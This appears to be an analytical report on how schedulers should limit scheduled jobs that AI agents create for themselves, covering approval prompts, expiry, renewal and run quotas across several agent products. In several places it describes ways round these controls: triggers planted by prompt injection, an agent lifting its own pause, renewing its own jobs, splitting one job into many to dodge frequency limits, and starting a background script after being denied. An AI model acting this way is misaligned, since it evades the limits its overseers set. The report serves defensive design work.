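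Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, studied assistants that watch a person's desktop activity and decide when to offer help. They trained a small model on the links between events and the files, apps and web pages involved. It scored 0.738 at picking out the moments that needed help, compared with 0.668 for the best language model tested and 0.5 for guessing. It took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, while the language models took 40 to 3,927. The language models were small, so the result doesn't show that a frontier model would do worse.

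The same study reports an average gain of 16.7 F1 points across 14 language models, but that gain comes from the whole system, which also selects the files and pages the assistant should consider. Choosing when to act, instead of making a suggestion at every event, added 3.2 points, less than giving the assistant the right material did.

In these designs, the language model never needs to set a time. The agent or its developer specifies what matters, and software that uses less compute watches for it. This moves scheduling out of the agent, but somebody still has to limit what that software can start.

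### Which uses need self-set timing

The evidence supports a fairly short list of uses that depend on agents setting their own triggers. The table lists each use with a control that could interfere with it.

| Use | Does the agent need to choose the time? | Control that may get in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reminder or appointment | No, the user names the time | An approval gate asks again about something the user just requested |
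| Daily digest, backup or hourly report | No, a fixed schedule works as well | With a seven-day expiry, a 30-day digest needs four renewals |
| Duties with known deadlines, such as broker orders | Usually not, if checks come more often than the deadline | A two-hour deadline needs at least 168 runs in 14 days, which a run quota may not allow |
| Waiting for a build, message or price | No, if an event trigger exists; otherwise a self-paced loop helps | A chain-depth limit can end the loop too soon |
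| Follow-up on the agent's own action | Yes, if the user doesn't know that one is needed | A self-scheduling ban, if the need arises during a scheduled run |
| Preparing for a date the agent discovers | Yes | An approval gate, if nobody is there to confirm |
| Continuing the agent's own work | Only if the work should go on without the user | A chain-depth limit or a self-scheduling ban |

A user can cover many follow-ups with one recurring job. A run every morning could read a list of pending matters and deal with whatever is due, much as OpenClaw's heartbeat works through its checklist. That would catch the supplier's missing reply on Wednesday without a new trigger, provided the agent had written it on the list, but it would not have caught the employment figures at 13:40. Agents therefore need to create their own triggers mostly for one-shot jobs where a few hours matter and the user doesn't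 know the time in advance. Scheduled runs that schedule their own follow-ups raise a separate problem, because each follow-up can schedule another.

The case for letting agents schedule their own work sessions is currently weaker because the agents that Shapira and colleagues observed rarely or never did so unprompted. Until someone measures how often agents use these sessions and what they achieve in them, limiting them has no known downside.

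## Does confirming each trigger at creation catch the bad ones?

An approval gate can catch only triggers that are already wrong at creation, not ones that are later forgotten or go stale, and only if the person who gets the request reads it properly. Studies of how people respond to agents' permission requests have had discouraging results, but none looked at people approving schedules, so they apply to triggers only by analogy.

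### Four designs

The weakest design is a notice. Claude Code reports a job's schedule and ID after creating it, and recent versions also print the time of the next run. *Springdrift* sends notices when a job starts, finishes or fails. The job is already live when the user reads these, so a notice doesn't prevent anything, but it does show that a trigger exists. In the ClawdBytes test, Claude wrote a schedule into a text file that OpenClaw never treated as a schedule, so a user who expected a job ID and a next run time would have seen neither.

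With a blocking prompt, the agent waits until the person says yes or no. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems that pause for approval, most of which ask about one command or call at a time. Covering triggers in Claude Code's manual mode would mean adding `CronCreate` to the tools that need permission. An agent that tries to create a trigger during a scheduled run may then be left waiting because nobody is there to answer.

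In Hermes, an agent can avoid that wait by creating the job paused, with a stored reason such as "Awaiting review", and carrying on with other work. Nous Research presents this as a safe way to try out a new job, but it would be a poor defence against an agent that an outsider has misled, because whoever creates the job chooses whether to pause it. The agent's scheduling tool can also resume jobs, so in an ordinary chat the agent could lift its own pause. To make the pause a real gate, Hermes would have to let only people resume jobs.

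Glean, which sells workplace search and AI agents, applies approval to classes of jobs rather than single jobs. Nobody confirms individual runs of its scheduled agents, so Glean's *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents* relies on two earlier checks. Administrators choose which tools may change data without a user's confirmation. If the customer also stops ordinary members from publishing agents, moderators review each agent before other people can schedule it. Glean has no separate approval screen and calls this use of publishing rights "the practical approval pattern".

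People set Glean's schedules, but the same approach would let an agent create any job that uses only approved tools. It requires few decisions, and an administrator makes them as part of the job. However, an administrator who approves a class of jobs can't tell whether a particular one is wanted, and a person running OpenClaw at home has no administrator.

### What the person needs to see

If Claude Code asked before storing the hourly build check, a request to call `CronCreate` with `0 * * * *` would mean little to most people. Approval prompts for ordinary commands already have this problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run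 whatever code the script contains.

A trigger is harder to judge than a command because a model will choose the commands later. The person can't review them in advance, so the request has to describe the job's limits instead. For the build check, a useful request might look like this:

```
Instruction:   Check whether the build of the release branch has
               finished. Report the result.
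Schedule:      Every hour, starting today at 15:00
Ends:          14 October at 14:20
Expected runs: 168
May do:        Read the build status, send you a message
May not do:    Change files, run other commands, contact anyone else
Created after: Your message "check every hour whether the build has finished"
```

The instruction and the last line let the user compare the job with what they asked for. The number of runs makes an excessive schedule easier to notice than a cron expression does, since 168 checks is a lot for a build that takes 50 minutes. The end date limits the damage if the user approves the job by mistake. The list of permitted actions matters most when the job runs unattended, and a scheduler can enforce it. In Hermes, each job can have its own list of tools, such as web and file access without a command line.

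*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes similar principles for approving agents' actions in general. A request should restate what the user wanted, tie the approval to the exact action, show the combined consequence and make its claims checkable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), drawing on practitioners' accounts, suggests showing whether the user could undo an action. Whether a trigger can be undone depends on what its runs do, because deleting a job is easy but doesn't recall the emails it has already sent.

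The scheduler should fill in the form from the stored job, because an agent misled by an outsider could write a reassuring summary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution. In that mode, a classifier allows or blocks actions in place of a person, and Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what the classifier reads so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

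A job can also change after somebody approves it. In Claude Code, a user can keep the default loop prompt in `loop.md`, and edits to that file take effect at the next run. Hermes loads a job's attached skills, which are reusable instruction files, each time the job fires. A Hermes job also switches models when the user changes the main model, unless the user has fixed a model for that job. A gate that checks only new jobs would miss these changes. Glean partly addresses this by deactivating a schedule after certain configuration changes, and each subscriber then has to turn it back on.

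### One approval for 168 runs

Approving the hourly job at creation takes one decision, whereas approving each run takes 168 over the seven days that Claude Code allows. Of those runs, 56 fall between 23:00 and 07:00, so if the user is asleep then, a third of the checks wait until morning, when they are useless.

Asking the user about each action inside a run is even worse, because one run can contain many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives this as a reason for having a model approve actions, since a user can't start a large task and walk away if Claude Code asks about every file change and shell command.

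A mistaken approval also applies to every run of the job. A user who approves an unwanted hourly job without reading the request has allowed 168 unwanted runs over a week. In Hermes, approving an hourly job with no repeat count allows 8,760 runs a year. The end date therefore determines how much the person is agreeing to. Having to renew the job lets them decide again when they know more about whether it is useful.

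### Which failures are visible at creation

Even a person who reads every request carefully can catch only some of the seven failures:

| Failure | Could a careful person catch it at creation? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwanted trigger | Yes | The request describes a job that the user didn't ask for |
| Planted trigger | Sometimes | The owner may notice an odd job, but an attacker can make it look ordinary |
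| Overload | Partly | The request can show the number of runs but not what each will cost |
| Multiplication | Partly | The person sees the first job, and later ones only if each needs approval |
| Forgotten trigger | No | The user still remembers it |
| Stale trigger | No | The reason for the job still holds |
| Missed run | No | An unanswered request can cause one, because the job never starts |

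The $6,000 Claude Code loop shows the limits of confirmation at creation. Its user started it deliberately, so a confirmation prompt would have asked them to agree to their own request. The prompt could have shown that a half-hourly job runs 336 times in seven days, but not how long the conversation would grow or that the user would forget about the loop.

*Agents of Chaos* describes a cron job that Flux created after an outsider's request. A confirmation prompt might not have stopped it, depending on who received the prompt. If OpenClaw had asked in the same Discord channel, the outsider could have approved the job. To guard against planted triggers, the prompt has to go to the owner through a channel that outsiders can't use.

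Software can catch some planted triggers before a person sees them. Hermes scans a job's prompt at creation and after each edit for signs of prompt injection (instructions that an outsider hides in text the agent reads) and for attempts to steal credentials or open a backdoor into the machine. But an instruction to send the week's sales figures to a certain address every Friday is not suspicious in itself. Only someone who knows that the address is wrong, or that nobody asked for the job, would object.

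### How carefully people read permission requests

Anthropic has published the most data on how users respond to permission prompts. Its engineering post on auto mode reports that users accept 93 percent of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 percent. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of what a coding agent tries to run is harmless and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of it.

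Anthropic's controlled experiment is more informative. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

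Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts: about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

These testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may take more care with their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team plans, which it did on 14 August 2026. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise than a pointless hourly check, so people might do even worse at catching bad triggers.

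The same post reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A request to create a trigger resembles a plan because one decision covers a lot of later work, so people may read it more carefully than a request to run a command. However, users also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often they catch something harmful.

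#### What happens with experience

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. By August 2026, according to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. An approval gate for triggers could be skipped in those sessions if it used the same permission system.

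Repeated approval could be a reasonable response to an agent that has proved reliable, but *Let the Agent Do It?* questions that explanation and suggests that habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working may be the cause. The file-problem reports suggest the same. Of the 290 reports, 80 involved actions that software approved automatically, and some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

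The best evidence that the same people become less strict over time comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had proposed. Their approval rate was 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. They also asked for fewer revisions and left 22 percent fewer comments on individual lines. The changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period.

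Better agents could explain part of the rise, though the researchers found that it tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the date. Reviews also took about 3.5 times as long to arrive. The researchers think reviewers spent less time inspecting the changes even though reviews arrived later, and they attribute the delay to longer waits in a queue.

Warning people about the risks may not help much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers, of whom 147 knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Those 147 had 2.76 times the odds of approving actions without close review, after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents, though the size of the difference is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). The survey can't show that knowing about incidents caused the difference, but it found no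 sign that this knowledge makes people more careful. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

### An illustrative calculation

The detection rates in this example come from Anthropic's experiment, and the other details are hypothetical. Suppose a user's agent asks for approval 60 times a day, for commands, file changes and triggers. The 55th request, prompted by an email, is for a daily job that forwards documents to a stranger. At the detection rate for late prompts, the user has a 5 percent chance of refusing it.

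Now suppose the software asks only about the riskiest requests, five a day. If the planted job is one of the five, the early rate of 17 percent applies. But the rule that picks out risky requests will sometimes miss a bad one. If it picks out 70 percent of bad triggers, the user's chance of stopping this one is about 12 percent (0.7 × 17). Asking less often is better as long as the rule picks out more than about 29 percent of bad triggers (5 percent ÷ 17 percent).

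Out of 20 such triggers, asking about everything would stop one on average, and asking selectively would stop two or three. In this example, then, neither design is good enough alone. The rates could be much better for a request as clear as the one above, but nobody has tested that.

### Asking less often

If reviewers have limited attention, it makes sense to save it for the triggers that could do the most harm. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, includes an example from Dayos, a company that automates business software. Before Dayos let an agent handle its internal IT requests, it scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

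Dayos let the agent handle about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer's approval. For another 30 percent, the agent could diagnose the problem but needed an engineer's approval to act. Dayos kept the agent away from the remaining 10 percent, which included security changes. A reviewer checks a sample of the fully automated cases every two weeks.

Triggers differ in one important way. Since nobody is usually present when they fire, the answer to the third question is nearly always no. This is a reason to ask before creating a job that can do lasting harm, even if the same action would need no approval while the user was watching. A set of tiers for triggers might look like this:

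| Trigger | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| A reminder the user asked for, which only sends a message | Notice |
| An hourly check that only reads data and ends with the session | Notice with an end date |
| A daily job that outlives the session and can email other people | Blocking prompt |
| A job that can delete data, make payments or change security settings | An administrator's approval in advance, or none allowed |

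Frequency needs a rule too, but a rule that checks each job separately is easy to evade. If the scheduler requires confirmation only for jobs that run more than once an hour, an agent can create 60 hourly jobs, each at a different minute, and run every minute without confirmation. The scheduler has to apply the limit to the combined frequency of all the agent's jobs.

Refusing a trigger may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way after a person denies a request. An agent that can't call `CronCreate` might start a background script, as Ash did.

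#### Reviewing a list every week

A weekly review can catch forgotten and stale triggers, which a gate at creation can't. A user who sees "Build check, hourly, 121 runs" on Friday will know if the build finished on Monday and the check is no longer needed. An hourly job created just after one review can still run 168 times before the next, so weekly review suits cheap jobs better than expensive ones. Listing ten jobs in one review also interrupts the user once instead of ten times, though users may learn to skim the list as they do permission prompts.

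The list must cover every job. Hermes keeps all of its jobs in one table, including any that scheduled runs create. A Claude Code user may have jobs in a session, tasks in the desktop app and tasks on Anthropic's servers, and would have to check all three. By default, Hermes also adds a short footer to each result it delivers, telling the user how to stop the job. This reminds the user that the job exists, unless the job stays silent when there is nothing to report.

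#### Letting a model check first

Anthropic's results suggest using a classifier as the first reviewer of new triggers, with a person deciding only the doubtful cases. In an earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. Its default rules cover agents that install cron jobs to keep access to a machine. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the web pages and emails the agent has read, so a planted email can't reach it directly. It may also detect that the user never asked for the cron job.

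Unwanted triggers could be harder to catch. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed. It could similarly mistake "Check whether the build has finished" for consent to an hourly check.

### What official guidance asks for

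IMDA's framework recommends human approval at certain checkpoints, including high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, and unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Users may add their own checkpoints. The list doesn't mention scheduled or recurring jobs. Under these criteria, a daily job that emails customers would need approval because IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible, but an hourly check that only reads data would not.

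Two other recommendations affect triggers more directly. IMDA advises organisations to limit an agent's permissions to a set time or session, which would give every recurring job an end date. It also advises them to refuse actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable. Under that rule, a run scheduled for 3 a.m. will fail unless somebody has approved its actions in advance.

IMDA also wants organisations to track approvers' rejection rates and response times, because few rejections and quick answers may be signs of rubber-stamping. Response times may mislead, though, because reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* took longer while inspecting less. Anthropic's experiment suggests a more direct check, in which a company would occasionally insert a harmless fake request for a bad trigger and see whether anyone refuses it.

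OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its first Top 10 for AI agents in December 2025. OWASP's announcement highlights hijacked agent behaviour, misuse of tools, and abuse of identities and privileges (OWASP, 2025). According to *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a summary of the full list by the security company Aikido, OWASP recommends requiring confirmation for sensitive actions. It treats agents that persist across sessions as a separate risk, called rogue agents, and recommends strict governance, isolation, monitoring and kill switches for them.

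Bank of Singapore, one of the companies in IMDA's framework, uses agents to draft reports on where customers' wealth comes from. These agents run only when a predefined workflow starts them, so there are no agent-created triggers to approve.

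## How long should a trigger live before it must be renewed?

Expiry removes forgotten and stale triggers, which an approval gate can't catch, but it will sometimes end a job that somebody still needs.

### Five ways to end a job

| Form of expiry | When it would end the hourly build check | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed age | Seven days after creation | It ignores how often the job runs |
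| Number of firings | After 100 checks | A daily job can last for months |
| End date | On the day the release ships | Somebody has to know the date in advance |
| Disuse | When nobody has touched the project for, say, 60 days | It is slow, and some useful jobs look unused |
| Stopping condition | When the build has finished | A model may misjudge whether that has happened |

Stopping conditions address stale triggers most directly because they end a job when the reason for it passes. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* describes how they work in Hermes, where a loop repeats a prompt within one chat session and is separate from the cron jobs discussed so far. The user can add a condition such as "until queue depth reaches zero", and after each run a second model, called the judge, compares the agent's reply with that condition. The agent can also end the loop by writing `LOOP_COMPLETE`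 on the last line of its reply.

Both methods rely on a model's judgement. The judge sees only the agent's account of the queue, not the queue itself, so an error in that account can end the loop too early or keep it going too long. Early endings occurred with GPT-5.4 in *SentinelBench*. If Hermes's judge stops working, the loop continues.

Hermes therefore also counts firings. After 100 of them, which Nous Research calls ticks, it pauses the loop. The user can change that number or set it to zero, which removes the limit, and can give a single loop a lower cap. For the build check, the command could be:

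```
/loop 5m check the build --until the build has finished --times 30
```

The first check runs immediately, so the 30th comes 2 hours and 25 minutes later. If the build takes 50 minutes, the loop should end after 11 checks.

Hermes's cron jobs have no such default. They run until the user removes them, unless the creator set a repeat count. Test runs that the user starts by hand don't count toward it, and neither do automatic retries after a network failure.

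According to Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks*, a task in the desktop version of its coding agent, Cortex Code, can end on a date, after a set number of occurrences, or never, which is the default. Only successful runs count as occurrences, so a task set to stop after ten runs will never reach its limit if it fails every time, even though repeated failure is a good reason to stop it.

A task that never expires is less risky in Cortex Code than it would be elsewhere, because a person creates each task by filling in a form, tasks run only while the app is open and the computer is awake, and the user gets a notification after each run. A task also turns off if somebody moves or deletes its project folder, which is a crude but easy way to check whether the reason for the job still exists.

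### Claude Code's seven days

Seven days after a recurring job is created, Claude Code runs it one last time and then ends it. The same rule applies to self-paced loops. Anthropic says the rule is meant to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. The *Scheduled Task Reference* for Qoder's command-line coding agent sets the same seven-day limit for recurring jobs.

The limit on Claude Code's scheduled tasks was originally three days. The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into a background worker with local scheduled tasks* reported that figure when the feature launched in March 2026. *Claude Code Deep Dive*, a tutorial series, reproduces a session from the same period in which Claude confirms a new job and says it "Auto-expires after 3 days". Claude Code Digest (2026), which summarises changes to the product's documentation, still gave three days on 23 March but gave seven on 3 April.

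Leaked code may narrow the date further. On 31 March, Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the company had accidentally included Claude Code's source in a routine update. A copy posted online, *source dump of claude code*, already has a default of seven days. If that copy comes from the leak, Anthropic made the change by the end of March.

According to a developer's comment in the code, seven days is long enough for users who want to check their pull requests every hour for a week, and it limits how long a session can last. Scheduled jobs had become the main cause of sessions lasting several days. After one change to the software, the 99th percentile of session length (the length that only one session in a hundred exceeds) rose from 61 minutes to 53 hours. Claude Code leaked memory during long sessions, and jobs with no end date would let the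 leaks grow indefinitely.

The comment doesn't mention the earlier three-day limit, so we can only guess why it changed. The example of the week's pull requests suggests one explanation, since a three-day job created on Monday morning ends on Thursday morning, before the week's work is done. The Digest attributes the limit to users' bills but offers no evidence. The memory problem suggests that Anthropic was concerned about its own software as well as users forgetting their jobs. A limit chosen partly to contain memory leaks may not be the right length for forgotten jobs.

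The copied code also lets Anthropic change the limit remotely, without releasing a new version, or turn it off by setting it to zero. Some built-in tasks of an assistant mode, such as a morning check-in, are exempt. The agent's `CronCreate` tool can't grant that exemption, but the scheduler reads it from the project's job file, so an agent with permission to edit that file could presumably add it.

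### What an age limit bounds

An age limit only loosely controls how many times a trigger fires, because that also depends on the interval between firings. The table compares Claude Code's old and new limits with Hermes's cap of 100 firings. It ignores small shifts in start times and Claude Code's extra last firing.

| Interval | Firings in 3 days | Firings in 7 days | Time until the 100th firing |
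| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every minute | 4,320 | 10,080 | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| Every 5 minutes | 864 | 2,016 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| Hourly | 72 | 168 | 4 days 3 hours |
| Daily | 3 | 7 | 99 days |

A single OpenClaw heartbeat cost $0.75 in the Notebookcheck story. At that price, a trigger that fires every minute would cost $7,560 over seven days, and one that fires daily would cost $5.25. A cap of 100 firings would limit each job to $75, but it would let a forgotten daily job run for more than three months, and it would end a minute-by-minute watch on a two-hour test run before the tests finished.

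A cap on firings limits overload, and an age limit determines how soon a forgotten job ends. A scheduler can apply both and end the job when it reaches either limit.

With self-paced loops, the same cap on runs can last for very different lengths of time. When a Hermes loop has no fixed interval, it starts with a one-minute wait and doubles the wait while the agent's replies stay the same, up to 15 minutes. A loop with new information at every run reaches its 100th firing after 99 minutes, while one whose replies never change takes about 24 hours. This is sensible, because a loop with new information comes back to the user sooner.

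The cap matters more in Hermes than it would in Claude Code, where closing the terminal usually stops a loop. In Hermes's desktop app, the background service keeps an active loop running after the user closes the window, and releases the session only when the loop stops, pauses or reaches its cap.

Neither a limit of 100 firings nor a three-day expiry would have stopped the $6,000 Claude Code loop, which ran 46 times in 26 hours. Only a limit on tokens or money would have stopped it.

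### Leases

Cary Gray and David Cheriton worked out the logic of expiry in *Leases* (1989) for a file server whose clients keep local copies of files. Before the server changes a file, it asks every client with a copy to agree, so that nobody goes on reading an old version. If one of those clients has crashed, the server could wait forever.

Gray and Cheriton solved this by giving each client its rights for a limited term, which they called a lease. A client renews its lease for as long as it needs the file. If it stops renewing, the lease runs out and the server can go ahead without having to find out whether the client has crashed or is merely unreachable.

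A user who has forgotten a job resembles the crashed client. The scheduler can't distinguish a user who is happy with an hourly report from one who no longer reads it. With an expiry rule it doesn't need to, because the job ends unless the user renews it, instead of running until someone cancels it.

Triggers differ from file system leases in who should renew them. In a file system, the client that holds the lease renews it, because the server only needs to know that the client is still working. Renewing a trigger is meant to show that somebody wants the result. A running job shows only that the scheduler works, so the renewal has to come from a person.

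#### How long the term should be

A short lease expires sooner after its holder crashes, but it needs more renewals. Gray and Cheriton concluded that short terms perform well for files, where a renewal is a quick message between two machines. Renewing a trigger takes a person's attention, so the best term for a trigger should be much longer.

A simple model makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose a job is useful for *L* days and then its owner forgets it. Each renewal costs *c*, counting the owner's time, and a forgotten job wastes *d* per day. With a term of *T* days, the owner renews about *L*/*T* times. If forgetting is equally likely at any point in a term, the job runs on for *T*/2 days on average. The total cost is:

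```
cost = c × L / T  +  d × T / 2
```

The cost is lowest when *T* = √(2*cL*/*d*). The table uses hypothetical figures of $1 for a renewal and 60 days of useful life.

| Job | Waste per day | Best term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily digest at $0.05 a run | $0.05 | 49 days |
| Hourly check at $0.05 a run | $1.20 | 10 days |
| Half-hourly check at $0.75 a run | $36.00 | 1.8 days |

Claude Code's seven-day expiry is about right for the hourly check, too short for the digest and too long for the expensive job. Because the formula takes a square root, bad estimates have a fairly small effect on the result. A renewal that costs four times as much only doubles the best term. The model includes only monetary costs, so for a job that can email customers, *d* should also include the harm a wrong message could do, which would shorten the term considerably.

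It also assumes that owners always renew a job they need. If an owner overlooks one renewal in 20 and losing the job costs $100, the average cost of a renewal, *c*, rises by $5, from $1 to $6. The best term for the hourly check then goes from 10 days to about 24. Anything that makes expiry less likely to end a needed job, such as a good warning, shortens the best term.

### When a needed job ends quietly

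Suppose an hourly server check sends a message only when something is wrong. Claude Code ends the check after a week, and from then on the user can't tell from the lack of messages whether the server is fine or the check has stopped. For this kind of job, expiry replaces the risk of a forgotten trigger with the risk of a missed run.

In the *Claude Code Deep Dive* session, Claude Code told the user about the limit when it created the job, but a week is long enough to forget that message. Anthropic advises users who need more time to cancel and recreate the job before it expires, but doesn't mention any warning that expiry is near. Users therefore have to remember the date themselves, even though the rule exists because they forget.

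Resuming a session can also hide the fact that a job has expired. If a programmer closes the terminal on Friday with a job that is five days old and resumes the session on Monday, the other jobs return without it. Hermes's label for overdue jobs wouldn't help here, because a deleted job has no next run time. Qoder shows users at startup which jobs came due while the program wasn't running, and the same message could list the jobs that had expired.

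Pausing a trigger is easier on the user than deleting it. When a Hermes loop reaches its cap, it keeps its prompt and interval, the terminal shows why it paused, and the user can resume it with one command. After a deletion, the user has to find or rewrite the prompt. Paused jobs accumulate and somebody eventually has to clear them out, but they use no tokens in the meantime.

A warning before the end would help even more. For the build check, created at 14:20 on 7 October, it could look like this:

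```
"Build check" ends tomorrow, 14 October, at 14:20.
Runs so far:      144
Last new result:  7 October, 16:00 (build finished)
Reply "keep" to run it for another 7 days.
```

The date of the last new result is the most useful part of the warning, because it shows the owner that the reason for the job passed six days ago. If the owner doesn't reply, the job should still end, since otherwise a user who ignores messages would keep every job running. The warning has to arrive when the owner is likely to see it. A day's notice that arrives on Saturday is useless to somebody who reads work messages only on weekdays, so a scheduler could keep the job running until the next working day.

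Jobs that report only problems need more than an expiry warning. They can send a short signal to an outside monitor after every run, and the monitor can alert the owner when a signal doesn't arrive. This also catches a crashed scheduler or a sleeping laptop, which an expiry warning would miss.

#### Ending jobs that nobody uses

Other platforms end automations after a period of inactivity. For example, GitHub disables scheduled workflows, which are automated jobs that run on its servers, in public repositories after 60 days without activity. This works well for abandoned projects but badly for a repository that exists only to run a schedule, such as a daily check of whether a website is up, because its files may not need changing for months.

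Users of such repositories can get around the rule by installing add-ons that automatically keep the repository active, for example by making an empty commit now and then. The repository's workflows then no longer expire, and nobody has to decide whether they are still useful.

Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office work, turns off workflows that haven't run for 90 days if the user has no premium licence. An hourly job never meets that condition, even if its owner stopped caring about it long ago. The rule instead affects workflows that wait for rare events, such as an annual form, and their owners may not find out until the form arrives.

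A recurring agent job counts as unused only if nobody has done anything with its results. A scheduler can sometimes observe this. If a user hasn't opened any of the last 30 reports in a desktop app, a renewal request is reasonable. But a report in a chat window may leave no sign that anybody read it, and a nightly backup goes unopened until somebody needs it. Disuse is therefore a better reason to ask the owner whether to renew a job than to end it without asking.

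Repeated failure is easier to measure. Power Automate turns off a workflow that has failed continuously for 14 days. In Nous Research's Hermes, the third failure in a row adds a note to the error message suggesting that the user fix, pause or remove the job. The job keeps running, which is safer if the cause is temporary but wasteful otherwise.

### Who may renew

In Claude Code, the agent can renew its own jobs because it has tools to delete and create them and doesn't need the user's permission to create one. A job's stored prompt could include an instruction to recreate the job when it is six days old. In the copied code, the scheduler counts a job's age from its creation, so the count would restart with each new job and the work could continue for as long as the session stayed open.

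No public account describes an agent renewing its triggers on its own initiative. More likely, a user who is tired of renewing a trigger will ask the agent to do it, much as GitHub users installed add-ons for the same purpose. The user has then knowingly chosen a permanent job, but the expiry date no longer protects against forgetting it.

Anthropic applies its seven-day limit to a self-paced loop as a whole. If the limit applied to each wake-up separately, no wake-up would come near seven days old, and the loop would never expire. Jobs that create other jobs need a similar rule, which requires the scheduler to track which job created which.

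By default, Hermes's self-scheduling ban prevents a run from renewing its own job, but also from ending it. If the user lifts the ban, a run can end its own job. Nous Research describes a job that watches for something, reports it once and removes itself, with the final report still reaching the user. Lifting the ban also lets the run create new jobs.

It would be better to let a scheduled run end its own job or bring the end date forward, but let only a person push the date back. Hermes already lets the user, but not the agent, switch a job to a different model. To stop an agent from getting round the rule by recreating the job under a new name, the scheduler could refuse any new recurring job until a person has sent a message since the old one expired. This would block an agent that is merely continuing its own work, while a user who still wants the job would only need to send a message.

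#### Renewing by habit

Even a person's renewal means little if they approve it out of habit. Someone with ten recurring jobs would make about 1,200 renewals a year under a three-day limit and about 520 under a seven-day one. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, so this person would probably approve most renewals with little thought.

This is a reason to vary the term with the job. With the terms in the table above, the daily digest would need renewing about seven times a year and the hourly check about 36 times. The half-hourly check would need renewing roughly every other day, which is tiresome but may be justified because the check costs $36 a day. An owner who finds this too tiresome has a good reason to run the check less often.

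Strict limits can also drive people to schedulers without them. Anthropic recommends desktop or cloud tasks to users whose jobs should last longer than seven days. Cloud tasks can fire at most once an hour, so a forgotten one can't exceed 168 scheduled runs a week. Desktop tasks can fire every minute. If a user moves a one-minute job there to avoid the weekly renewal, it no longer stops after 10,080 firings and can fire that many times every week, as long as the app stays open and the computer stays awake.

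## How many pending jobs and runs should an agent be allowed?

An expiry rule ends each job eventually, but an agent can still hold dozens of jobs at once and run them as often as the scheduler allows. Quotas limit that. A scheduler can cap:

- the number of pending jobs
- the shortest interval between two firings of a job
- the number of runs per hour or day
- the number of runs in progress at the same time
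- the tokens or money that runs use

Many products limit the number of pending jobs and set a minimum interval between runs, because a scheduler can check both when the agent creates a job. Multiplying the job limit by the number of runs per day that the interval allows gives the maximum daily runs from recurring jobs. The ChatGPT limits below come from OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Kindo, which sells an agent platform to businesses, publishes its defaults in *Scheduled Agents*.

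| Product | Pending jobs | Shortest interval | Most firings a day | Date of the limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, in a session | 50 per session | 1 minute | 72,000 | November 2026 |
| Hermes loop | 1 per session | 30 seconds | 2,880, but the loop pauses after 100 | Undated |
| ChatGPT Free | 3 per user | 1 day | 3 | October 2026 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 5 per user | 1 hour | 120 | October 2026 |
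| ChatGPT Pro | 15 per user | 1 hour | 360 | October 2026 |
| Kindo | 5 per organisation | 1 hour | 120 | Undated |

Google's Gemini app allowed up to ten active scheduled actions in July 2025, according to Android Authority's *Gemini now lets you schedule tasks ahead of time* (2025). In Gemini Spark, a newer Gemini service, jobs on a timer can run at most once an hour, according to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*.

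In the desktop version of Claude Code, the limit on how often a job can run depends on who sets the schedule. The scheduling form rejects anything more frequent than once an hour, but Claude can schedule a run every 30 minutes if a user asks for it.

### From 72,000 firings to 720 runs

A cap of 50 jobs does little to limit spending. Fifty jobs that each fire every minute come due 50 × 1,440 = 72,000 times a day. At the $0.75 that one OpenClaw heartbeat cost in the Notebookcheck story, those runs would cost $54,000.

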